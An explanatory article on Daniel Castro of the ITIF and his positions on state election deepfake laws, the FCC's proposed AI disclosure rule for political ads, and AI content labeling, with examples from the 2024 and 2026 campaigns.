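# Daniel Castro on deepfakes and state election deepfake laws

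## Who is Daniel Castro, and what did he make of the first state deepfake laws?

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C. He joined in 2007 and, according to ITIF (2026), became president on May 4, 2026, succeeding Robert Atkinson, who founded the organization in 2006. Castro was previously vice president and ran ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which he founded and, according to ITIF's *Daniel Castro*, still directs. Before joining ITIF, he audited computer security at federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office. ITIF describes its mission as promoting "policy solutions that accelerate innovation and boost productivity", and it holds that public policy should almost always lean toward spurring innovation. Companies, foundations and individuals fund it. ITIF's *Our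 Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Anthropic, Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association. Some of these donors run the platforms or build the AI tools that deepfake laws could regulate, and others have a commercial stake in who controls a performer's image. ITIF says that it keeps its editorial independence. The funding is relevant context for Castro's arguments about what platforms and AI companies should have to do, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong.

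### The kinds of state law

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or audio recording, usually made with AI, of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* lists 28 states with laws on deepfakes in political communications as of January 9, 2026, up from 21 a year earlier.

Some of these laws are time-window bans, which forbid certain election deepfakes for a set number of days before a vote. Kuckuk (2025), in *Deepfakes in Elections*, a National Conference of State Legislatures briefing for Utah legislators, put Minnesota and Texas in this group. Disclosure requirements are far more common. More than twenty states on Kuckuk's list let people publish manipulated or AI-made election media if it carries a notice. A deception disclosure tells viewers that the media is fake or manipulated, while an AI label tells them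 only that AI was used in making it, whether or not it deceives anyone. Platform duties, which legally require online services to remove or label what their users post, are the rarest. Kuckuk named only California as having rules for platforms, and a federal judge has since barred the state from enforcing its removal and labeling law against X and Rumble.

In practice, the types overlap. Ballotpedia found that more than half of the 28 states apply their law only within a certain number of days of an election, and that most exempt media that carries a disclosure. The laws have also been little used. Larkin (2025) compared eighteen of them in *Regulating Election Deepfakes* and found no apparent prosecutions for manipulated media in the 2024 elections.

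Federal law limits what these statutes can do. Courts often apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, to laws that restrict political speech. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting reminded legislators in *AB 730* (2019) that the Supreme Court has extended the First Amendment even to false statements. Mandatory disclaimers raise the separate problem of compelled speech, in which the government forces someone to say something. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post, so a state can pursue a video's maker much more easily than the site that carries it.

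### Election deception: Texas and California

Castro assessed the first state election deepfake laws when they were only months old, in *Deepfakes Are on the Rise*, a January 2020 column for the magazine Government Technology. He divided the problem into three harms: deceiving voters, putting people into pornography without their consent, and exploiting a person's likeness commercially. His election example came from an MIT conference, where researchers showed how they could fake a live interview with Vladimir Putin. He called the Texas and California laws "good steps toward preventing campaigns from using deepfakes to attack their opponents" but said they would do nothing to stop foreign political interference.

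The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 751* (2019) in May 2019, and it took effect on September 1, though Castro wrote that it passed in September. The short law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must also have been made to deceive. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

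The law covers only video, so it does not apply to a faked recording of a candidate's voice. It requires that a person both make and publish the fake, which seems to exclude someone who only shares another person's. It does not exempt satire or labeled fakes, although a conspicuous label would make intent to deceive hard to prove. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed a bill that also covered misleading images and audio, but the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 893* (2025) is its referral to a House committee that April.

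California's law is longer and more careful. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) on October 3, 2019, so Castro had the month right here. For 60 days before an election, the law bars anyone from distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual media of a candidate with actual malice and with the intent to injure the candidate's reputation or trick a voter. Actual malice, a term from libel law, means that the speaker knows the material is false or recklessly disregards the truth. To count as materially deceptive, the media must seem authentic to a reasonable person and leave that person with a fundamentally different impression from the one the unaltered original would give. The second condition suits a doctored recording better than a video generated from nothing, which has no original to compare it with.

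The candidate shown in the fake is responsible for enforcing the law. The candidate can ask a court to stop distribution and can sue for damages, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. A distributor can avoid liability by including the disclosure "This video has been manipulated", which must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text in the video. Satire and parody are exempt.

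Castro also wrote that the law excludes news broadcasters, which is roughly true. A newscast is exempt only if it acknowledges questions about the media's authenticity, and news websites and periodicals must state clearly that the media misrepresents the candidate. But a station paid to run a deceptive ad is exempt without having to tell viewers anything.

The California law was due to expire in 2023. The California Legislature has renewed it twice, most recently through *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which keeps it in force until January 1, 2031. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 686* (2026), saw no reason to think that a 2025 ruling against a broader California law put this one at risk, though the committee is part of the legislature that passed the law.

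Neither law singles out AI. An earlier Senate version from the Texas Legislature (2019) covered only video "created with artificial intelligence", but the final text dropped those words. In California, the Assembly committee said that the bill covered any intentional manipulation that a reasonable observer would believe. The bill replaced a 1998 act on doctored campaign photographs, which legislators had written after a candidate in Illinois pasted his face over someone else's to make it look as if he had attended a bill signing. Crude edits can spread as widely as sophisticated ones. Earlier in 2019, millions of people watched doctored videos in which House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words, and The Mercury News' *California has a new deepfakes law in time for 2020 election* (2019) noted that they were less sophisticated than deepfakes.

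The two election laws that Castro praised are technology-neutral, meaning that they apply whether or not anyone used AI. He did not mention this in 2020, although it became central to the rule he later proposed. Both laws also bind everyone, including private citizens. Castro noted this about California's law, but the benefit he saw in both was that they restrain campaigns.

### Two different worries about free speech

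Castro devoted one sentence of the column to the case against these laws, writing that some First Amendment activists were concerned the laws might unduly restrict free speech. He did not name the activists. Their objections were probably similar to those raised against the California bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the bill. It thought the test for liability, whether a reasonable person would have formed a "fundamentally different" impression of the candidate, was too vague and likely to suppress political speech. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) predicted voter confusion and malicious lawsuits, and thought the exemptions for journalists were too narrow. In 2016 a federal appeals court had struck down an Ohio law against false campaign statements, partly because nothing guaranteed a decision before election day. California's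 news publishers saw the same flaw in the bill, since damages awarded after the vote would not make the election fairer.

Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, defended the bill. He argued that defamation of a public figure loses its constitutional protection when the speaker knows the statement is false or recklessly disregards the truth, and that the bill used exactly that standard. His argument works well for fakes that ruin someone's reputation but is weaker for the rest of what the law covers. The statute also forbids media meant to deceive people into voting for a candidate, which can include flattering fakes that don't defame anyone.

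Castro's caution is milder than any of these objections. He advised lawmakers to draft carefully so that the laws would not weaken free speech or "undermine legitimate uses of the technology", and told states considering similar laws to proceed cautiously because the technology was changing fast. He did not say that Texas or California had gone too far. Half of his concern is about the technology rather than speech, as one would expect from ITIF.

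### Sexual images and commercial likeness

For the second harm, Castro relied on a count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that detects deepfakes. It had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them nonconsensual pornography. The pornographic videos had drawn more than 134 million views and mostly showed the faces of famous women, as DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* also reported. Castro slightly overstated the growth when he described the total as double that of December 2018. The earlier figure was 7,964, which makes the increase 84 percent, according to SouthGATV's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*. Fewer than 600 of the videos were not pornography, and election fakes could have been only some of those. But the count dates from the summer of 2019 and doesn't measure how much damage a single well-timed political fake might do.

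The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019), which Castro discussed, lets people sue those who create and disclose sexually explicit deepfakes of them, as well as those who knowingly spread such material made by someone else. Castro noted that they can sue even if the creator labels the content as fake. Under the election law, by contrast, a label is a complete defense. The difference makes sense because telling voters that a video is fake prevents the deception, but labeling pornography as fake does not prevent the injury to the woman whose face appears in it. Castro credited the law with trying to balance this protection with free speech by exempting newsworthy material and matters of public interest. The statute adds that such images are not newsworthy merely because the person depicted is a public figure.

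Castro was wrong that California was the only state to have acted. The Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) had already extended a criminal law on nude images to cover fake ones made from a recognizable person's picture. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video* (2019) reported that the change took effect on July 1, 2019. By January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes.

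Castro wrote that the California law would give victims "some recourse", but that it would not help them if the source was anonymous or outside the state's jurisdiction, and would not stop the content from circulating. His last point is slightly too strong, since the statute allows a court to issue an injunction. But an injunction requires a defendant who can be found, and copies may already be on other sites.

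Castro had no new law on commercial likeness to assess, but he described a failed New York bill, supported by the Screen Actors Guild, that would have let people control the commercial use of their image and voice during their lives and let their heirs do so for 40 years afterwards. It would also have forbidden a "digital replica" of someone without their consent. He explained that performers wanted the bill because they charge for the use of their likeness and the technology could soon put them in productions they had nothing to do with. He did not evaluate its terms or discuss its limits. New York did enact a law the following November, and it took effect in May 2021. Ochoa pointed out in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the law protects a likeness for 40 years after death, but only for people who die on or after the date it took effect.

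### What a state cannot reach

Castro broadly supported states punishing people who use deepfakes to do harm. Most of the laws "generally take the right approach", he wrote, because they make it unlawful to distribute deepfakes with malicious intent and give people in the state a remedy. That description fits California's election law best. The state's law on sexual images depends on consent, so someone who makes and releases such a video without it can be liable even without malice. Malice mainly affects the damages, raising the statutory maximum from $30,000 to $150,000.

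Castro questioned how far a state's power extends. A Texas prosecutor can charge a campaign consultant in Houston but can do little about a propaganda office abroad, and a victim in California cannot easily sue an anonymous account. He wrote that state laws would therefore be "only a first step", that websites would also need to take deepfakes down, and that the federal government might have to set the rules for doing so.

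The column does not mention Section 230, the obvious obstacle to state rules requiring websites to remove deepfakes. California's election law expressly preserves the immunity of online services, and Virginia's law on sexual images does not hold service providers responsible for what others post. A coalition that included the ACLU had cited this gap in opposing the California bill, arguing that it was least likely to apply where voters were most likely to encounter deepfakes. Castro saw the gap as a reason for federal action, but he did not say what a federal takedown rule should require of websites or who would decide that a video was fake.

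## What kind of election deepfake law does Castro recommend to states?

Five years after that column, Castro proposed his own rule to state lawmakers. On April 29, 2025, while still ITIF's vice president, he testified to the Alaska Senate State Affairs Committee on Senate Bill 2, which combined a disclosure requirement for election deepfakes with limits on how state agencies use AI. ITIF had also testified on the subject in February 2024, according to its *Testimony to the Alaska State Legislature* (2025), but the text it now publishes is Castro's 2025 testimony. He had proposed the same rule to the Federal Communications Commission in August 2024.

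Castro (2025), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, described three ways deepfakes could damage an election. Voters may believe a fake video in which a candidate says something offensive. A fake of somebody else can also hurt a candidate, for example by showing a controversial figure endorsing them. If deepfakes become common, voters may also come to distrust genuine recordings of what a candidate said or did.

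Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor who testified at the same hearing, thought the loss of trust was the greatest danger. According to the minutes, the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2025), he said that recent elections showed little use of deepfakes to sway voters, but that people were getting worse at recognizing the truth. He added that constant warnings about online content could lead them to distrust everything. Disclosure laws, including the one Castro recommends, don't directly address this problem, because labeling fake videos does not in itself restore trust in real ones.

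### What the rule covers

Castro recommends a narrow law that would bar campaigns and other political organizations from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive media" that uses someone's likeness to injure a candidate's reputation or manipulate people into voting against the candidate. They could avoid liability by including a clear and conspicuous notice that the content is fake.

Castro did not define "other political organizations". The phrase clearly covers parties and political action committees, but it may not cover advocacy nonprofits or think tanks. It excludes people acting on their own, which exempts private hoaxers as well as satirists. Castro told the committee that election laws can hold legitimate political organizations to common rules but cannot stop foreign adversaries, who are beyond the reach of domestic law. He said the laws also would not stop parody, satire and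 criticism that the First Amendment protects when individuals act independently.

Castro's rule would probably not have applied to the robocalls of January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The man responsible had no formal ties to any campaign, as Larkin noted, and the calls told people to stay home rather than to vote against someone. The Federal Communications Commission still fined him $6 million for breaking its rules on call spoofing and caller ID.

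The organization must also act "knowingly", which presumably means it knows the media is deceptive. This test is harder to meet than California's, which requires only recklessness. A campaign would have a defense under Castro's wording if it passed on a damaging clip without checking it.

The rule does not mention AI, and Castro did not define "materially deceptive" media. The term usually means media that would give a reasonable viewer a false belief about what a person said or did. That person does not have to be the candidate, so the rule covers the fake endorsement from a controversial figure. It would not cover an invented scene with no recognizable person in it, such as fake footage of a riot.

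The harm must be to a candidate. Castro's wording seems to describe the aim of the media rather than its result, so a candidate would probably not have to prove that it lost them votes. Because the rule covers only attacks on candidates, a campaign that fabricated a bishop's praise for its own nominee would have a good argument that no notice was necessary. California's 2019 law, by contrast, also covers fakes meant to win votes for a candidate. Castro's rule also excludes fakes about ballot measures, unless they attack a candidate.

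Finally, the rule would apply all year, and a properly labeled fake would be lawful even on the eve of the vote. Most states with election deepfake laws also allow labeled fakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, and 28 of them required disclosures, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning.

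### Five principles, and the laws they count against

Castro gave the committee five principles for writing an election deepfake law. He did not criticize any state by name in his written testimony, so matching the principles to particular statutes requires inference.

Castro wanted the same rules for all deceptive media, whether or not AI produced it. A talented impersonator can fake a candidate's voice, and makeup and prosthetics can copy the candidate's appearance; his example was Tina Fey playing Sarah Palin. A campaign can also use ordinary photo software instead of AI to make an opponent look older, heavier or darker-skinned. His argument counts against the laws in nine states that, by Larkin's comparison, named AI as a creation tool, including Utah, Colorado and Arizona. It counts less against Minnesota's law, which does not mention AI but covers only fakes that are "substantially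 dependent upon technical means", rather than on another person's skill at impersonation, and so would not cover a performance like Fey's.

Castro also wanted to protect beneficial uses. He thought it reasonable in many contexts for a campaign to generate videos of its candidate answering questions or speaking a language they don't know, if the candidate consents. Because even basic editing software increasingly relies on AI, a broad rule would put disclaimers on most digital media, and he expected voters to stop noticing them. Wisconsin's law looks vulnerable to this objection. Larkin found that it covers communications that contain synthetic media and are meant to influence voting, even if no one could mistake the content for reality.

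Castro also thinks the notice should warn of deception rather than of AI. He preferred California's statement that a video "has been manipulated" to a statement that AI created it, because he considered California's wording more informative and less likely to give AI a bad name. New Hampshire's required wording mentions AI and also tells the viewer that the speech or conduct "did not occur", so he would object only to the mention of AI.

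Castro argued that transparency requirements would be "useless" without effective enforcement, because a campaign could release a deepfake a few days before an election knowing that nothing would happen until people had voted. He wanted candidates to be able to get an injunction (a court order to stop running the ad), compensation for the harm, and punitive damages to deter others. Texas does badly by this standard because its 2019 law creates a crime, so the candidate has to wait for a prosecutor to act. Most states do better. Larkin counted fourteen out of eighteen that allow injunctions, and the count leaves out California, whose 2019 law also allows them.

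The last principle was to regulate the political organizations that create and share deepfakes, and not the email providers, video services and social networks that carry them. Castro argued that if every state told online services how to treat political content, the rules would overlap and conflict. The principle is clearly aimed at California's attempt to make platforms remove or label election deepfakes. It would also save several of ITIF's donors a lot of work. In 2020 Castro had suggested federal takedown rules. That suggestion is compatible with the principle, since his objection in Alaska was to fifty sets of state rules, but he did not repeat it there.

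Castro's recommendation focuses on organizations, so states such as Texas and California would have to exempt private citizens from their laws to follow it, though he did not say this.

### How Senate Bill 2 compared

The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2025), sponsored by the Republican senator Shelley Hughes, resembled Castro's rule in its general design. It relied on disclosure, had no time window and let candidates seek damages and injunctions, but on several points it was broader than he recommended. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the bill well written. Castro neither endorsed nor opposed it.

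Under the bill, anyone who made an election-related communication containing a deepfake, or hired someone else to make it, would be liable if they knew or "reasonably should" have known about the deepfake, so carelessness was enough. The bill did not require intent to hurt a candidate, and it also covered ballot propositions. Castro's rule is about distribution, but the bill did not cover people who only shared a deepfake, unless they removed the notice. It therefore did not require platforms to police what users posted.

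Hughes told the committee that the bill was technology-neutral because it covered Photoshop as well as AI. This was mostly right, since the definition covered any "computational processing technique", which includes photo software but not Castro's example of an impersonator in prosthetics.

The bill required a strangely worded notice: "This communication has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence or by another means." Read literally, that applies to every communication. It would not tell voters that the candidate never spoke the words, which is the one thing Castro wanted a notice to convey. The bill's remedies for deepfakes also did not mention punitive damages, although its section on state agencies did.

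Scott Kawasaki, the committee's chair, asked Castro whether other states had overregulated technology and then had to scale back their laws. Kawasaki recalled an Alaskan cell phone law so broad that the legislature had to correct it a year later. Castro answered that some states had passed AI laws with poor definitions and ineffective labeling requirements. He repeated that too many labels make each one less effective and that the rules bind only legitimate actors.

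The committee held Senate Bill 2 that day. Hughes had already suggested removing its deepfake section because other legislation covered the subject. One such bill, Senate Bill 33, was closer to Castro's recommendations because it applied only to people who acted knowingly and expressly shielded online services and broadcasters that carried other people's messages. Cost was also a problem for Senate Bill 2. Kawasaki cited an estimate of $5.6 million for operations and $2.5 million for contracts, which Hughes thought unnecessary.

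The bill never got another hearing, according to the Alaska State Legislature's *Bill SB 2* (2025), and it died in committee when the legislature ended its session in 2026, according to LegiScan's *Alaska Legislature*. An earlier Alaska deepfake disclosure bill also failed, and AGORA's *Alaska Senate Bill No. 177* lists it as defunct. Legislators never amended SB 2, and nothing in its official history suggests that Castro's testimony changed the text.

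### Three videos

Suppose a candidate's campaign releases a realistic AI video of her opponent promising to close the district's only hospital, something he never said. The law Castro recommends would prohibit the video, however long before the election it appeared, unless a clear notice told viewers it was fake. Senate Bill 2 would also have required a notice. In Texas, the campaign would risk prosecution only if it published the video within 30 days of the election.

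If a comedian with no connection to the campaign made and posted the same video as a joke about the opponent's record, Castro's rule would not apply, because the comedian is not a political organization. Senate Bill 2 would have applied unless the video qualified for the bill's exemption for satire and parody. Castro's approach is simpler for the comedian, who wouldn't have to persuade a judge that the video is satire. But it would also leave an anonymous supporter free to post the video to fool people. And the rule as he stated it has no separate exemption for satire by campaigns, so a campaign would have to argue that its parody was not materially deceptive.

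In the last video, the candidate uses AI to deliver her own stump speech in Spanish, which she does not speak. If the translation is faithful, Castro's rule requires nothing, since the video injures no candidate and does not mislead anyone about her views. Hughes agreed that translation was a good use of AI and wanted the bill to stay narrow, but her text was probably too broad. It covered realistic media that showed someone saying something "that did not actually occur" *or* that left a fundamentally different impression from the original. The candidate never spoke the Spanish words, so the video seems to be covered under the first condition alone. According to the minutes, Hughes joined the two conditions with "and" when she described the definition to the committee, in which case a faithful translation would not be covered.

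### Enforcement in 2024 and 2026

Larkin found no apparent prosecutions over the 2024 elections, which fits Castro's worry about enforcement but is weak evidence for it. If Persily was right that few people used deepfakes to sway voters, there may have been little to prosecute. Some campaigns may also have obeyed the laws. And a count of prosecutions leaves out private lawsuits, the remedy Castro prefers.

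The 2026 campaign is a better test because political organizations used deepfakes openly. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud old posts that the real Talarico had written on X. In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, released six ads using AI, one of which showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, reported that the group's AI ads had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. The song implied that he favored "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

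Asch (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* that Talarico's opponent, Attorney General Ken Paxton, had put out an AI attack ad of his own by September 11. The election was on November 3, so Texas's window did not open until early October. The law did not cover any of these ads when they first ran.

Castro had worried that a fake released in the final days before an election would come too late for a remedy, but the Texas ads appeared so early that there was no violation to remedy. His rule would avoid this problem because it applies all year. The ads also support his focus on political organizations, because a court can reach a candidate, a party committee and an advocacy group.

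It is less clear whether his rule would have required a notice on each ad. The March ad falsely suggested that Talarico had read the posts aloud, but he did write them, and a court might not consider the difference material. Few viewers would believe the ad that showed him singing in a dress was real footage. It misled people mainly about his policies. Attack ads have always done that without AI, and Castro's rule does not address it. Even with a notice, the ads might have been nearly as effective. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake, according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

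Other candidates tried to use the law and found it slow or of little use. Freemon and Dial (2026) reported in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* that Vikki Goodwin, Patrick's Democratic opponent, filed her complaint in September over two AI ads. One video showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The 30-day window had not opened, so Goodwin argued that it should be counted from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the ads. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democrat Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over a video in which a fake Cooke promised corruption and free health care for "every illegal alien". Walker reported that Van Orden replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

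The fullest test of a disclosure law came in Colorado. In June the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank campaigning against a tax measure, posted a video showing State Senator Cathy Kipp as a grocery cashier who refuses to give a customer change. Kipp, who had sponsored the measure and was running for reelection, filed a complaint on August 5, exactly 90 days before the vote. It was the first complaint filed within the law's time limits, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. Two weeks after she complained, the state decided to investigate. The video was still up on August 24.

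A hearing officer dismissed the case in late November, after voters had approved the measure. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that he found the disclaimer too small and too brief, at about three seconds, but considered the video satire, which the law exempts. Two other complaints were still pending.

Castro warned about this kind of delay. FP1 Strategies, a Republican agency, made an award-winning deepfake for Senator John Cornyn's primary campaign in one day, according to Shamy's *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (2026), while Colorado took more than three months to decide a single complaint. But a faster process would not have helped Kipp, who lost because of the satire exemption. Montana's regulator similarly decided in August that a political committee's AI mailers were satire and announced that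 three complaints would fail, according to the committee's own lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). A federal judge then barred the state from enforcing its disclosure law against the committee, a ruling that bears on whether Castro's proposed rule is constitutional.

Injunctions would make these judgments harder. The Colorado hearing officer had weeks to decide whether the cashier video was satire, which the statute did not define. A judge asked to stop an ad on the Friday before an election might have only a few hours, and a mistaken order would silence lawful political speech when it mattered most.

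## Why does Castro oppose labels that say content was made with AI?

In 2024, Castro made his most detailed case for warning voters about deception rather than about AI when he opposed a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations.

### The FCC proposal

The FCC proposed requiring stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. Under the proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) published on August 5, stations would ask ad buyers whether their ads included such content. If they said yes, the station would have to tell its audience: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could read the notice aloud or show it on screen for at least four seconds. The proposal covered ads about political issues as well as ads for candidates,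 and it also applied to cable and satellite companies when they controlled the programming.

An ad needed the notice even if it misled no one. The FCC defined AI-generated content as images, audio or video "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depict a person or an event. It acknowledged that campaigns had long doctored pictures with Photoshop, but thought AI had made convincing fakes easier and cheaper to produce. It also expected AI to help small campaigns compete and let candidates address voters in more languages, and it did not propose to restrict any of these uses.

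Two commissioners dissented, including Brendan Carr. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) objected that the FCC was regulating political speech "at the eleventh hour" and echoing an initiative of the Democratic National Committee. Public comments closed on September 19, less than seven weeks before the election, and there is no sign that the commission adopted the rule. Carr later became chairman. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, from March 2026, Carr (2026) counted roughly 1,274 other rule provisions that the FCC had cut in a year. By that October, the FCC was considering looser rules on AI in campaigns. In *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Swenson (2026) reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones.

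### The Center for Data Innovation's objections

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), which Castro directed, urged the FCC on August 23 to abandon the proposal. It objected first to the definition, which covered routine editing. An ad would need an announcement if the campaign used AI to remove a stranger from the background of a photo or to open a candidate's closed eyes, but not if it made the same edit by hand. Some campaigns might not know that their software used AI.

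The FCC's definition was arguably worse than the center claimed. "Computational technology" could include any photo software, so a station might have had to say an ad used AI when it didn't. The FCC probably didn't intend this, since it described Photoshop as older than AI tools.

The center also pointed out that campaigns mislead people without AI. They have dressed actors or staff in police uniforms to suggest that the police support them. Recent ads had passed off Italian fighter jets as American ones and used a Russian oil rig to represent American natural resources. AI labels would not address any of this, but neither would Castro's own rule, which covers only media that uses someone's likeness to hurt a candidate.

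Castro also objected that labels could mislead viewers. A label would make a candidate's honest message look suspect if AI was used to deliver it in a second language, while an ad full of lies but made without AI would have no label and might look truthful by comparison. These predictions are hard to reconcile with his other worry, that voters will stop noticing labels, because a label nobody reads can't discredit an honest ad. Labels might still mislead viewers until people got used to them.

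Finally, the FCC has no authority over social media or streaming services. Voters who were used to labels on television might assume that an unlabeled ad on Facebook contained no AI. S&P Global (2024) quoted a lawyer who thought the rule could push advertisers online, where their ads would not need a disclaimer.

The center's own examples from the 2023–2024 campaign support this last objection. Governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign tweeted fake images of Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci. Trump used his own network, Truth Social, to share fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him. The fake Biden voice reached New Hampshire voters by phone. The FCC's rule would not have applied to any of these. The rule would have covered a television ad in which a group supporting DeSantis used a fake Trump voice, which the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute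 at New York University, cited in its own comments.

Other examples show that AI labels are a poor way to separate deceptive content from other content. The Republican National Committee made a 30-second video entirely from AI images of an imagined second Biden term, with China invading Taiwan and an American city in ruins. Viewers hardly need a label to know that scenes from the future are invented. A candidate for the Georgia House of Representatives cloned his own voice for podcasts and said this gave him more time to meet voters. The Swift images are a harder case for Castro because they falsely suggested an endorsement, and his rule covers only attacks.

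The center asked the FCC to leave the matter to state and federal election law, which could cover every medium. It also proposed the deception disclosure that Castro later recommended in Alaska. The law firm Pillsbury saw a similar problem with the FCC's approach. It noted that most state disclosure laws covered only deceptive AI, so broadcasters could face conflicting rules or have to put several notices on one ad.

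But federal election law has not filled the gap. On September 19, 2024, the Federal Election Commission approved an interpretation of its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. The Brennan Center thought this ban would reach only candidates who pretended to act for a rival and people who used a candidate's identity to raise money. An ordinary attack ad containing a deepfake does neither. In practice, Castro's advice left election deepfakes to the states.

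### Supporters and a stronger critic

The best argument for the FCC's rule came from Public Citizen, a consumer rights group. It argued that a deepfake is more like direct evidence than like an ordinary false claim, because the victim has to persuade people not to believe their own eyes and ears. The harm comes from viewers believing the recording is real, so telling them beforehand that AI generated it should largely prevent that harm. This argument justifies a warning on realistic fakes, but not the same warning on a retouched photo.

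Public Citizen saw that difficulty and wanted the rule to cover only content that AI had mostly generated or significantly edited, such as a video of someone saying words they never said. It cited Meta, whose "Made with AI" labels on lightly retouched pictures had confused and annoyed users. Meta then made the labels on edited content less prominent. The Brennan Center came closer to Castro's position. It supported an FCC rule but called the draft both too broad and too narrow. It proposed covering content that would leave a reasonable viewer with a substantially different understanding of events, including fakes made without AI. It suggested a notice that the ad contained information "substantially manipulated" by AI "or other technical means".

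With those changes, the main remaining dispute is who should make the rule. Castro preferred election law because it can treat every medium alike. The Brennan Center thought the FCC should do what it could in the meantime, since television and radio still carried most political advertising and several state laws exempted broadcasters.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, opposed the rule on broader grounds than Castro. FIRE (2024) agreed with him that the notices would mislead, calling them a "scarlet letter" for harmless and deceptive ads alike. It also argued that Congress had never given the FCC the power to require them, and that federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, which should also rule out a notice that discredits them. Public Citizen thought the same law allowed disclosures and wanted the FCC to say so formally, because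 uncertainty was discouraging stations from labeling even ads they knew to be deceptive.

FIRE's constitutional objection also applies to Castro's proposal. FIRE considers any mandatory disclosure compelled speech, even a purely factual one, and expects journalists and opponents to expose false ads. Castro wants the government to require a notice, as long as it is the right one. Both agree that any duty should fall on the campaign that makes the ad, not the station that carries it.

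### Watermarks and what a label leaves undone

In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, published that December, Lisinska and Castro (2024) extended the case against AI labels from political ads to everything AI produces. Several governments wanted AI companies to mark their systems' output, often with a watermark, which is a signal placed in the content itself. Anyone with basic editing skills can remove a visible watermark. An invisible one, such as a pattern hidden in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, is harder to remove, but editing can damage it and more advanced methods can strip it out.

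Viewers may also need a different tool to detect each company's watermark. People who want to deceive can choose an open-source model that adds no watermark, or work from a country that does not require one, so the lack of a watermark does not show that content is real.

These technical points are weak objections to the FCC's proposal, which relied on stations asking ad buyers about AI use instead of on a hidden signal. An ad would run without the notice only if the campaign lied or didn't know how the ad was made. But Lisinska and Castro also argued that even a label that works perfectly can fail to prevent harm. Some people will overlook or misunderstand it, and a deepfake made to humiliate someone may do so even when most viewers know it is fake.

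The report recommended a separate remedy for each harm. Campaigns should disclose materially deceptive media, whether or not they used AI to make it. Laws against sharing sexual images without consent should cover fake ones. When someone uses AI to copy a protected work, the owner should rely on existing intellectual property law, as with any other copy. These remedies suit the harms better than a single label for all AI content, although relying on existing law adds nothing for owners who find it inadequate. The report's election remedy was also slightly broader than the rule Castro gave the FCC and later Alaska. It covered media that could "mislead voters", which would seem to include the Swift images.

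For ordinary content, Lisinska and Castro preferred voluntary labels under C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a secure record of a file's origin and edits. Its backers include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which fund ITIF directly or through their parent companies. The report acknowledged that people can strip out this record too. But removing it from a genuine photo only leaves viewers unsure about the photo, while they may believe a fake if its warning is removed.

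### What labels do to trust and persuasion

To test whether AI labels make political ads look suspect, researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with AI labels. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants found candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when their ads carried a label, whether the use of AI was deceptive or harmless. Labels on attack ads hurt the attacker more than the target, whom participants rated as more trustworthy.

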